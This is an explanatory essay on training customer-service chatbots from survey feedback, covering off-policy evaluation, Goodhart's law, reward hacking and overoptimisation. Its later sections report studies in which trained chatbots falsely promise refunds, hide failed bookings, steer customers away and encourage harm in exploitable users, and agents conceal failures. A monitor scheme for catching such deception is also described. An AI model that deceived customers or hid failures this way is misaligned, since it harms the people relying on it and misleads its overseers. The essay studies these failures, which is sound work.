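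Predicting the missing answers helps only if the clues account for why people stayed silent. Without useful clues about the second version's customers, the model would predict that the chatbot solved 75% of the silent customers' problems, the same rate as for those who answered, and the company would count 750 solved problems instead of 600. The model could recover the correct figure if the customers who clicked "None of the above" were exactly those whose problems remained unsolved.

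Karampatziakis and colleagues used the original survey reward to measure the benefit of the predicted answers, so their result is good evidence only for customers who answer surveys. To learn about the others, a company would have to contact some of them at random and ask.

### Estimating how a different policy would have scored

Off-policy evaluation uses a company's chat logs to estimate whether a new policy would do better than the one that produced them. It relies on the conversations in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would have done. This works only if the old policy chose its actions partly at random and the system recorded how likely each choice was.

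Each logged conversation receives an importance weight,

$$w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)},$$

where *xᵢ* is the situation, *aᵢ* is the action the chatbot took, μ is the old policy's probability of taking it and π is the new policy's. A conversation counts for more if the new policy would take that action more often. The estimate of the new policy's average reward is then a weighted average of the logged rewards, Σ*wᵢrᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*. Sajeev and colleagues used this version for the Microsoft bot.

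For example, when customers type "charged twice", an old policy shows them a help article 90% of the time and asks a clarifying question 10% of the time. The new policy would always ask the question. Of 1,000 logged conversations, the 900 with an article get a weight of 0, because the new policy would never show one. The 100 with a question get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. If 70 of those 100 customers were satisfied, the estimate for the new policy is 70%, but it is based on only 100 of the 1,000 conversations.

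The effective sample size expresses this loss:

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_{i} w_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i} w_i^2}.$$

In the example, the effective sample size is (100 × 10)² / (100 × 10²) = 100. When all the weights are equal, it is the number of conversations.

The loss can be far more severe in a real system. Karampatziakis and colleagues considered a bot with 20 possible actions that takes its preferred one 90% of the time and otherwise picks any of the 20 at random. If a new policy makes the same choice as the old one half the time and an arbitrary choice the rest, the effective sample size is only 1% of the logged data.

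Out of 100,000 conversations, the policies agree in 50,000. In these, the old policy nearly always took the shared action, and each conversation where it did gets a weight of about 1.1. In the other 50,000, the old policy had only a 0.1/20 = 0.5% chance of taking the action the new one wants, which leaves about 250 usable conversations, each with a weight of 200. These 250 account for half the total weight in the estimate, so a few unusual customers among them can change the result substantially. The formula gives an effective sample size of just under 1,000.

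Unanswered surveys reduce the effective sample size further. If a fifth of customers answer, it falls to about 200 conversations. A problem resolution rate of 60% then has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points either way, which is larger than the improvement from most changes to a chatbot.

Karampatziakis and colleagues got much steadier estimates by exploring more selectively, ranking the candidate actions and giving the more plausible ones a higher chance of being chosen. They also penalised new policies in training for departing from the old one, which increased the effective sample size up to fivefold with little effect on the average reward. Capping the largest weights also steadies the estimate but biases it, and they regarded it as a temporary fix.

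A company that keeps close to the old policy can judge only modest changes with confidence. It cannot judge an action the old policy never took, however many conversations it collects. The problem is worse for chatbots that write their own replies, because they rarely repeat a reply word for word.

The method also relies on accurate records. Microsoft's bot used the customer's ID and question to set its random choices, so a customer who repeated a question would see the same options. When another system began sending blank IDs for many customers, the offline estimates stopped matching the live results. Thompson sampling also does not directly produce the probabilities needed to calculate the weights. Sajeev and colleagues suggest logging the counts behind each draw and estimating the probabilities afterwards by simulation.

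The team used off-policy evaluation to choose which policies to test live in the part of the bot that worked out what customers were asking about. A candidate needed a higher estimated reward than the current policy and a low variance. This spared customers some bad experiments. However, the estimate used conversations in which both policies would have offered the topic the customer clicked, even if the rest of the menu differed, and the other options on a menu can affect what people click. The estimate also left out some of the measures the company cared about, which is one reason the team based the final decision on live tests.

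Off-policy evaluation estimates the reward that the company chose to log, so more data doesn't correct a bad reward signal. Even with unlimited conversations, the second of the two hypothetical chatbots would still score higher.

### Feedback that customers type

A customer who skips the survey may still have expressed dissatisfaction in the conversation itself, for example by writing "that's not what I asked". In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for remarks like this in two public collections of conversations with general assistants: WildChat, which comes mostly from people using a chatbot for everyday tasks, and LMSYS, which comes from a site where people try out and compare language models.

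The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of the messages later in a conversation contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. People rephrased their request, pointed out a mistake, supplied a correction or asked for something the reply had left out. These messages are valuable to a company because they often identify the fault, which a "no" in a survey does not.

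Feedback is difficult to find automatically. A language model that searched complete conversations for feedback found only 36% of it, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Liu and colleagues used this detector for their larger analyses, so those results describe only the feedback it could detect.

Those analyses still revealed a serious problem with praise. Requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than requests picked at random. When the researchers read examples, they found people praising the assistant for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS, some users praised the model to encourage it to go further, as part of a "jailbreak", an attempt to talk the model into ignoring its safety rules. A milder equivalent in customer service would be a customer thanking a chatbot for promising a refund that company policy does not allow.

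A model trained to produce whatever earns praise would learn from these cases too. Liu and colleagues report that training towards praised replies and away from criticised ones can make a model worse. They instead tried having a stronger model rewrite the original replies to address users' complaints. Training on the rewritten replies helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests. They concluded that user feedback reveals a good deal about users but is a noisy training signal.

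Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute that conclusion in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* and attribute it to the way researchers measure improvement. They planted errors in good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect, and asked models to improve the answers with and without feedback from a simulated user. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it. A larger model fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it.

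They then looked at just the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the error. A strong language model acting as judge should have preferred the corrected version every time, but it did so for 80.9% of the small model's answers and only 54.6% of the larger model's. On answers from real conversations, it chose correctly in 54% and 34% of cases. A test that relies on a judge that can't recognise corrections will underestimate how useful feedback is.

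Liu and colleagues' own results hint at the same problem. They used a reward model to compare replies that a stronger model had rewritten in response to a complaint with replies that the same model wrote from scratch. The rewritten replies won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it was not.

The evidence from planted errors is the stronger part of the reply, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. For real conversations, they used a language model to judge whether an answer had fixed the problem, and its judgements agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (κ = 0.24, against 0.81 for planted errors). They also discarded about half of the real feedback because it expressed a personal preference, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan, that should not change the answer for everyone. Most importantly, Don-Yehiya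 and colleagues tested whether feedback helps a model revise one answer. They did not train a model on it, so their experiment does not show whether the complaints of past customers make a chatbot better for future ones.

### From reading the logs to training on them

A company's logs might show that customers more often answer "no" to a satisfaction question after the chatbot apologises, probably because it apologises when something has gone wrong. If an analyst blames the apologies instead, a colleague can read twenty of the conversations and catch the mistake before the company changes the chatbot.

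A training program given the same logs may make apologies rarer. The next month's logs then contain fewer apologies, and so less of the evidence that could correct the error. Exploration guards against this particular mistake if the chatbot sometimes apologises and sometimes doesn't in the same situation, because the comparison is then fair.

It offers no such protection against a misleading reward. If training moves a chatbot from the first invented version towards the second, the reward rises because fewer dissatisfied customers answer the survey, and those customers are missing from the data for the next round. A reward model fitted to the new survey would learn from 40 complaints instead of 80, although the chatbot had failed 400 people both times.

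## Why training on a proxy can make service worse

Survey scores can mislead because dissatisfied customers skip the survey. They can also mislead when customers answer honestly, because customers who believe a chatbot's false promise will say that the chatbot solved their problem.

### An invented refund request

For example, a customer might ask for a refund 45 days after buying a subscription, when the company allows refunds only within 30 days. The chatbot can refuse and explain the rule, promise the refund anyway, or immediately transfer the customer to a person. If it promises the refund, the customer still won't receive it, because the billing system applies the rule regardless of what the chatbot said.

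The table gives invented results per 100 conversations for each action. The reward is 1 for a "yes" in the survey, −1 for a "no" and 0 for no answer.

| Chatbot's action | "Yes" | "No", then asks for a human | Leaves silently | Average reward | Counted as resolved ("yes" or silence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | 10 | 30 | 60 | −0.20 | 70% |
| False promise | 35 | 5 | 60 | 0.30 | 95% |
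| Immediate transfer | no survey | no survey | no survey | 0 | 0% |

The false promise scores highest on both measures. Leaving out silent customers, as in the training of Microsoft's bot, widens its lead. The false promise then averages 0.75 and the refusal −0.50. The 35 customers who said "yes" understood the question and answered truthfully, and nobody at the company decided that the chatbot should lie.

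### How far training moves the chatbot

How often the trained chatbot makes the promise depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training favours a higher reward over staying close to the old policy. A common way to set this pressure is to train for

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here π₀ is the old policy, π is the new one and *r* is the reward. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and *t* is the price of moving. A low *t* therefore means high pressure. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy with the highest possible *J*:

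$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/t},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the objective gives *J* = *t* log *Z* − *t* KL(π‖π\*). The term *t* log *Z* is the same for every policy, and KL(π‖π\*) is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other policy can score higher.

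Suppose the old chatbot refuses 70% of these requests, falsely promises a refund for 5% and transfers 25%. At *t* = 0.5, the factors are e^−0.4 = 0.67 for a refusal, e^0.6 = 1.82 for a promise and 1 for a transfer. Multiplying each old probability by its factor gives 0.469, 0.091 and 0.250, and dividing each of these by their sum gives the new probabilities.

| | Old policy | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.1 |
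|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | 70% | 58% | 7% |
| False promise | 5% | 11% | 74% |
| Immediate transfer | 25% | 31% | 19% |
| Average reward | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.21 |

Under mild optimisation pressure, the chatbot mostly behaves as before, although it lies to twice as many people. Under strong pressure, lying becomes its usual response. The reward is the same in both cases, so a company can't judge how dangerous a reward is without knowing how hard it will train the chatbot on that reward. Real training only approximates this formula, but it changes the chatbot's behaviour in the same direction.

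### A penalty for customers who come back

The company might try to catch bad answers by subtracting 1 for every customer who returns within 72 hours. Zendesk waits 72 hours before its check, and that is also the longest recontact window in Fin's reports.

But customers who were promised a refund wait for it. If they discover after 30 days that the promise was false, none of them returns within the window, and the reward for the promise stays at 0.30. The penalty can even increase the share of false promises. If 20 of every 100 customers who are refused a refund return within three days to argue, the reward for a correct refusal falls from −0.20 to −0.40, and at *t* = 0.1 the share of false promises rises from 74% to 79%.

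A 60-day window would catch the lie. If 80 of every 100 deceived customers return, the reward for the false promise falls to −0.50, and at *t* = 0.1 the chatbot makes that promise in about one of every 800 requests. But it would now transfer 95% of the customers who make this request, because a transfer scores zero however much staff time it takes. The company would also have to wait two months for each complete reward. A bot that updates every four hours, as part of Microsoft's did, would update 360 times in that period.

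### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In the refund example, 100 requests under the old policy produce about nine "yes" answers, 80% of them from customers whom the chatbot had correctly refused. After training at *t* = 0.1, 100 requests produce about 27 "yes" answers, and only 3% come from such customers. An analyst who had learned from the old logs, with good reason, to trust a "yes" would now be wrong almost every time.

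Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The mildest is regressional. Any imperfect measure contains some noise, so whoever picks the highest score also picks good luck. If the true quality *G* and the noise both follow normal curves, and the noise averages zero, then the expected quality of a version with score *m* is

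$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \bar{G} + (m - \bar{G})\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

Suppose the true quality of chatbot versions varies about as much as the test's random error. The fraction is then one half, and a version that scores six percentage points above average is probably only three points better than average. No company can avoid this loss, but it doesn't make service worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, with this kind of noise, a higher score always means higher expected quality.

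Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. Here optimisation moves the system into situations where the old relationship no longer holds. The company learned what a "yes" meant from a chatbot that rarely made false promises, and training then made false promises common. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that such changes often come with little or no notice. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns, from ordinary answers, that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

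How bad this gets depends on how large the gap between score and value can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that further optimisation can become useless or harmful if very large gaps are common enough. If the goal varies more at the extremes than the gap does, optimisation remains useful, a case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls benign. In customer service, a cheerful closing sentence probably adds a little undeserved reward, while a false promise of money can add a great deal. Strong training will therefore teach the chatbot to make such promises if it is able to.

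Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes something that used to accompany success without changing success itself. Intercom's Fergal Reid reported that slower replies bring Fin more confirmed resolutions. If that is right, adding a delay would be an example. The crudest form is to change the measurement directly, for example by showing the survey only to customers who seem pleased.

In adversarial Goodhart, another party exploits the measure for its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them for the money. Paying the vendor per resolution carries a similar risk, since the vendor controls the chatbot. The chatbot itself could also exploit the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, but researchers have since observed manipulation in experiments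 with simulated customers.

### Work that nobody measures

Economists have studied a version of this problem in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so few contracts tie pay to results, even where some results are easy to measure. They cite a dispute over tying teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

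Their model of a home renovation shows how a bonus can do harm. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not whether he is careful and gives good advice. Without any care, the job is worth nothing to her. For a flat fee, the contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours, and he will divide them between speed and care as she asks because he has no preference. If she adds even a small bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays him more than an hour spent on care. He then spends no time on care and the job becomes worthless, so the best bonus is zero.

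This result depends on the assumption that time spent on one task is lost to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best bonus rate for the measured task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly further effort on the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. Suppose *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 1. If the tasks compete and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus rate is 0.5. If effort on one task makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.5, the best rate is 1.5.

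Many support questions resemble the case where the tasks help each other. A customer who asks how to reset a password will be satisfied if the instructions work, so a reward for satisfaction also encourages accuracy. When policy forbids a refund, satisfaction and accuracy compete, because no reply can both refuse the money and promise it. A company that trains on satisfaction may therefore find that its chatbot improves on most questions but gets worse at refusals. The comparison with a contractor is loose, since a chatbot has no working hours to divide, but in both cases the reward favours what it measures at the expense of what it leaves out.

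The theory applies more directly to the vendor. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that strong incentives for output suit workers who own the assets they use, because those workers lose money if they neglect the assets. A fixed wage is better when workers don't own the asset, it matters, and its value is hard to measure. A business's reputation with its customers is such an asset. It belongs to the business, and damage to it hurts the vendor only slowly, through cancelled contracts.

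When work is hard to measure, the economists recommend weaker incentives, limits on what the worker may do, and separate jobs for tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure. A company could separate the jobs by letting a fixed program decide who gets a refund and training the language model only to explain the decision. The model could still learn to word a refusal so vaguely that customers mistake it for an approval.

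### Is any proxy immune?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that training could never exploit. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Each *J* is a policy's average reward, so moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and makes the real outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

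"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

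Unlike a robot that either cleans a room or leaves it, a chatbot built on a language model chooses its replies with probabilities, which training can adjust by any amount. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score.

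The refund request shows why. Suppose a better proxy ranks the three actions correctly but undervalues transfers.

| | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | 1 | 1 |
| Immediate transfer | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| False promise | 0 | 0 |
| Always transfer | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Refuse half the time, lie half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a chatbot that always transferred customers started lying half the time instead, its proxy score would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 while the true value fell from 0.8 to 0.5. A proxy must therefore correctly reflect how much better one action is than another, as well as which is better.

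The theorem does not cover a choice among a fixed number of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues proved that some useful unhackable proxy always exists. An A/B test between two finished chatbots is such a choice, but their proof does not guarantee that a company's survey is an unhackable proxy.

A proxy can be "hackable" without training going wrong. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that training might never reach. They also noted in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

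*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition of reward hacking. If a proxy correlates with the true reward under the old policy, training on it counts as reward hacking when the new policy does worse than the old one on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues.

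By this standard, whether service has become worse can depend on how a company weighs different outcomes. Suppose customers ask for forbidden refunds in 2% of conversations, and in the other 98% a "yes" on the survey is a good guide to whether the problem was solved. Training raises the share of solved problems in ordinary conversations from 60% to 65%, and the share of false promises in refund conversations from 5% to 74%. In every 10,000 conversations, the chatbot solves 490 more problems and makes about 140 more false promises. Survey scores would rise, but service would be worse if one false promise does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a solved problem does good.

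### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how the true reward changes as a model trains harder on an imperfect proxy for it. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to pick the better answer in each pair. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the smaller models.

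The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In best-of-*n*, the model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The other formula is for reinforcement learning. The coefficient α controls the early gain, and β controls the later loss.

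With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* gain peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At *d* = 3, or about 22,000 answers, the gain is a quarter below its peak. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after seeing all the data.

Larger reward models and more data reduced the loss, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than guessing. A KL penalty, the tether in the refund calculation, worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at the same distance from the old policy, although the team warned that this might depend on their settings. They also calculated that collecting fresh feedback and fitting a new reward model in each of *k* rounds should add β*d*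 log *k* to the final gold score, assuming the coefficients stay the same from round to round.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model does not remove the problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a sufficiently capable system that maximises an imperfect proxy does worse than the status quo, whereas a sufficiently constrained one can do better.

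How much harder can a company train if it collects more feedback? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true gain:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

*K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the true reward across answers, and *p* is the fraction of the feedback that is relevant to a given request. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the old policy cannot raise the limit, and the chatbot may exploit errors in the reward model.

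If the gain is proportional to √log *M*, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the square-root formula explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the best gain. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape. These numbers do not apply directly to a support chatbot, because customers answering a survey rate one reply instead of comparing two.

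These experiments also leave out the main problem with the refund request. The curve describes the errors a reward model makes when imitating its source of feedback. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that a gap between that feedback and what people really want is a separate cause of over-optimisation, which their set-up could not capture. A reward model that predicted every survey answer perfectly would still score the false promise highest, and more surveys would make the company more certain of this wrong ranking. If customers' answers served as the gold score, that score would keep rising while more customers waited for money that would never arrive.

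### When a proxy is safe enough to optimise

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risks, argues that a proxy needs validation under the optimisation pressure it will face, because a correlation in past data does not show what happens when a system maximises the proxy. The paper does not claim that every proxy becomes harmful. A company training a support chatbot should therefore test the reward on cases where the pleasing answer and the correct one differ, even if they are rare in the logs. If a false promise scores higher than a correct refusal, the company should fix the reward before training on it.

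The reward must also cover the period in which harm appears, which is 30 days for the false promise. A company that can't wait 30 days needs another way to prevent such promises.

The most reliable way to prevent false refund promises is to remove that action. In the tethered-policy formula, an action with an old probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Software can have the same effect by blocking any promise of a refund that the billing system hasn't approved. Customers would then no longer wait for refunds that the rules forbid, but training at *t* = 0.1 would give 27% refusals and 73% transfers. Staff would have many more requests to handle, so the company would still need to include the cost of transfers in the reward.

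No company can list every harmful reply in advance, so the amount of training matters too. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the available policies or the optimisation, and checking the result before deployment. Mild optimisation does less damage when the reward is wrong. Fresh feedback can correct a reward model that no longer matches customers' answers, but neither measure can correct answers that were misleading from the start.

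The company therefore needs a measure that it doesn't use for training or for choosing between versions. For refunds, an employee could compare the chatbot's replies with the written rules, without waiting for customers to complain. In 200 randomly chosen requests like those in the invented example, the employee would expect to find about 10 false promises under the old policy and 22 after mild training at *t* = 0.5.

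## Experiments with simulated customers

Chat logs seldom show whether a chatbot solved the customer's problem. When a program simulates the customer, researchers know what the customer wants and can check whether the chatbot made the booking or issued the refund. They can then train a chatbot to satisfy these simulated customers and separately measure how often it solves their problems.

### An early reward based on expert ratings

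Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, trained dialogue systems to increase interaction quality, the 1-to-5 rating that expert listeners gave the 200 Pittsburgh bus calls. Experts rated the calls instead of customers because customers' own ratings vary widely. A neural network learned to predict the experts' ratings from signs of trouble such as failed speech recognition and repeated questions, without any information about what the caller wanted.

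For a conversation of *T* turns with a final rating of *q*, the reward was

$$R = 5(q-1) - T.$$

A more common reward was 20 − *T* for a completed task and −*T* for a failed one, where *T* is the number of turns. A failed eight-turn conversation rated 4 would earn −8 under that reward, but 7 under the satisfaction-based one.

Ultes tested a reward for smooth conversations in five simulated domains: hotels and restaurants in Cambridge and San Francisco, and laptops. Systems trained on this reward completed about as many tasks as systems trained directly on task success, and estimated user satisfaction was higher. The gain in satisfaction is the weaker finding, because the estimates came from the same kind of program that supplied the reward, and no person rated the new conversations.

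Ultes also found that earlier tests of such programs overstated their accuracy because they used parts of the same call in both the training and test data. When each call was kept entirely in one set or the other, an older program correctly identified 44% of cases instead of 55%. The 54.9% that Ultes and colleagues reported in 2016 may be too high for the same reason.

These systems chose among 16 to 25 kinds of action, such as asking for a detail or confirming one, so they had little room to please users with invented answers, far less than a chatbot that writes its own replies.

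### A chatbot that hides a failed booking

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta language model that already had safety training, on feedback from simulated customers. A customer asks the chatbot to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The chatbot calls a booking tool, which always returns an error. The customer sees only the chatbot's messages, so a lie about the booking goes unnoticed at first.

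Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the customer's follow-up messages and rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the customer would. Its rating instructions included the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. For example, a 50% chance of a 6 and a 50% chance of an 8 produced a reward of 7.

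In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of conversations and the program ranked them by average reward. The top sixteenth counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, so 160 conversations yielded ten good and ten bad examples. Training with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) then made the replies in the good examples more likely and those in the bad examples less likely, and the updated chatbot started the next round. KTO suits customer feedback because it only needs individual replies to be rated good or bad.

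The original model behaved acceptably in the booking conversations. Within a few rounds, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if the tool had never failed, or to talk the customer out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The team had prepared 12,800 openings for these conversations and never used one twice, so the chatbot had learned a general strategy.

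The chatbot's instructions may have helped it learn to hide errors. They prohibited giving ticket details unless a tool call had succeeded, a rule its lies sometimes broke. But they also made a great customer experience its primary goal and stated that the customer would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. Few companies would include that hint in a prompt. Without it, the chatbot might have taken longer to discover that hiding errors was rewarded, although random variation in its replies could still have led it there.

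When the team had the chatbot write private notes before each reply, it stopped inventing booking details but still didn't mention the error. In one example, it wrote in its notes that mentioning the error was "not helpful". Williams and colleagues caution that such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters. A simpler training method, in which the chatbot copied only the best conversations, gave similar results in early tests, though more slowly. A chatbot trained to advise people on risky choices such as gambling also lied about bookings when the team moved it to the booking task. A company therefore can't assume that training a chatbot on one kind of question won't affect its answers to others.

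These are all small models from 2024, and no direct replication of the booking experiment appears to have come out since. The booking tool also fails far more often than a real one would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it would.

### When only a few customers can be fooled

In the booking experiment, every customer was easy to deceive because none could see the tool. In another setting, the team tested a mixed population of users, who told a therapy chatbot about habits such as overspending or drug use. "Gameable" users rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged the habit, while the others rated it highly if it discouraged the habit. The chatbot also received notes about each user's character.

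Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating nearly everyone else properly. The training method helps to explain this, because only 6.25% of all conversations got a thumbs up. If the gameable users gave the highest ratings, their conversations could make up about a third of the thumbs-up examples.

The notes described gameable users as gullible, which made them easy to identify, so the team replaced those descriptions with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned even faster. In another version, half the users were gameable, the chatbot had no notes, and every conversation opened the same way, so it could tell the two kinds of user apart only by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others,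 even though the others would have rated honest advice highly.

A support chatbot with access to account histories could have similar clues and might learn, for example, which customers complain when a promised refund doesn't arrive. The experiment does not show this, because the team ran the 2% test only on therapy conversations.

If 2% of customers are affected, an employee who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none that involve an affected customer. Standard public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not reveal the problem either, because the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model.

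### Attempts to prevent the deception

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the public tests, which could mislead a company that relied on them.

The researchers then had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point harm score, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

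In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer customers away from booking instead. This happened even though the filter had access to the tool's errors and its instructions explicitly counted hiding them as deception. Unlike a false claim, which contradicts the record, a question about the weather in New York looks harmless on its own. Customers might also find the steering harder to notice than a missing ticket.

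Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that a fixed filter will always be vulnerable to this kind of adaptation. They write the observed score of a policy as its true value plus an evaluation error:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \Delta(\pi).$$

A dishonest policy can score at least as high as the best honest one only if its evaluation error exceeds the honest policy's by at least the difference between their true values. The proposed remedy is to train a monitor alongside the chatbot. The monitor sees everything the chatbot did and earns a reward for exposing deception. A third program checks the monitor's accusations, and the chatbot loses reward for those it confirms. The penalty has to exceed what the chatbot gains by deceiving.

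In a role-playing test with small models, this reduced deception 26.0% more effectively than the strongest alternative. Li and colleagues did not test it on the booking task, where ordinary software could catch the most obvious lie by comparing the chatbot's claim with the booking tool's response. A trained monitor would still be needed to detect the steering.

Telling an agent to report its failures may not be enough either. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. They observed agents concealing failures and taking steps nobody had asked for, and changing the prompt reduced this only to a limited extent. A chatbot might therefore hide a failed booking for reasons other than being trained on satisfaction.

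### A food-delivery agent with a voucher budget

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, built a more elaborate reward for an agent that handles complaints about cold, late or missing food. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, used anonymised service conversations to create customer profiles with different temperaments and demands. A language model played these customers and rated their satisfaction at the end of each conversation. On each turn the agent replied and could also issue a voucher.

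For turn *t* of conversation *i*, the training signal was

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \operatorname{Norm}\left(R_{O,i} + R_{P,i,t} - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{voucher}]\right).$$

*R*_O is the customer's final satisfaction. *R*_P is a score for that turn from another language model, which gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of several principles, such as empathy and compliance with company rules. The last term subtracts λ if the agent issues a voucher on that turn, and Norm puts the results on a common scale. A voucher that raises satisfaction by 0.2 is worth issuing if λ is 0.1, but not if λ is 0.3.

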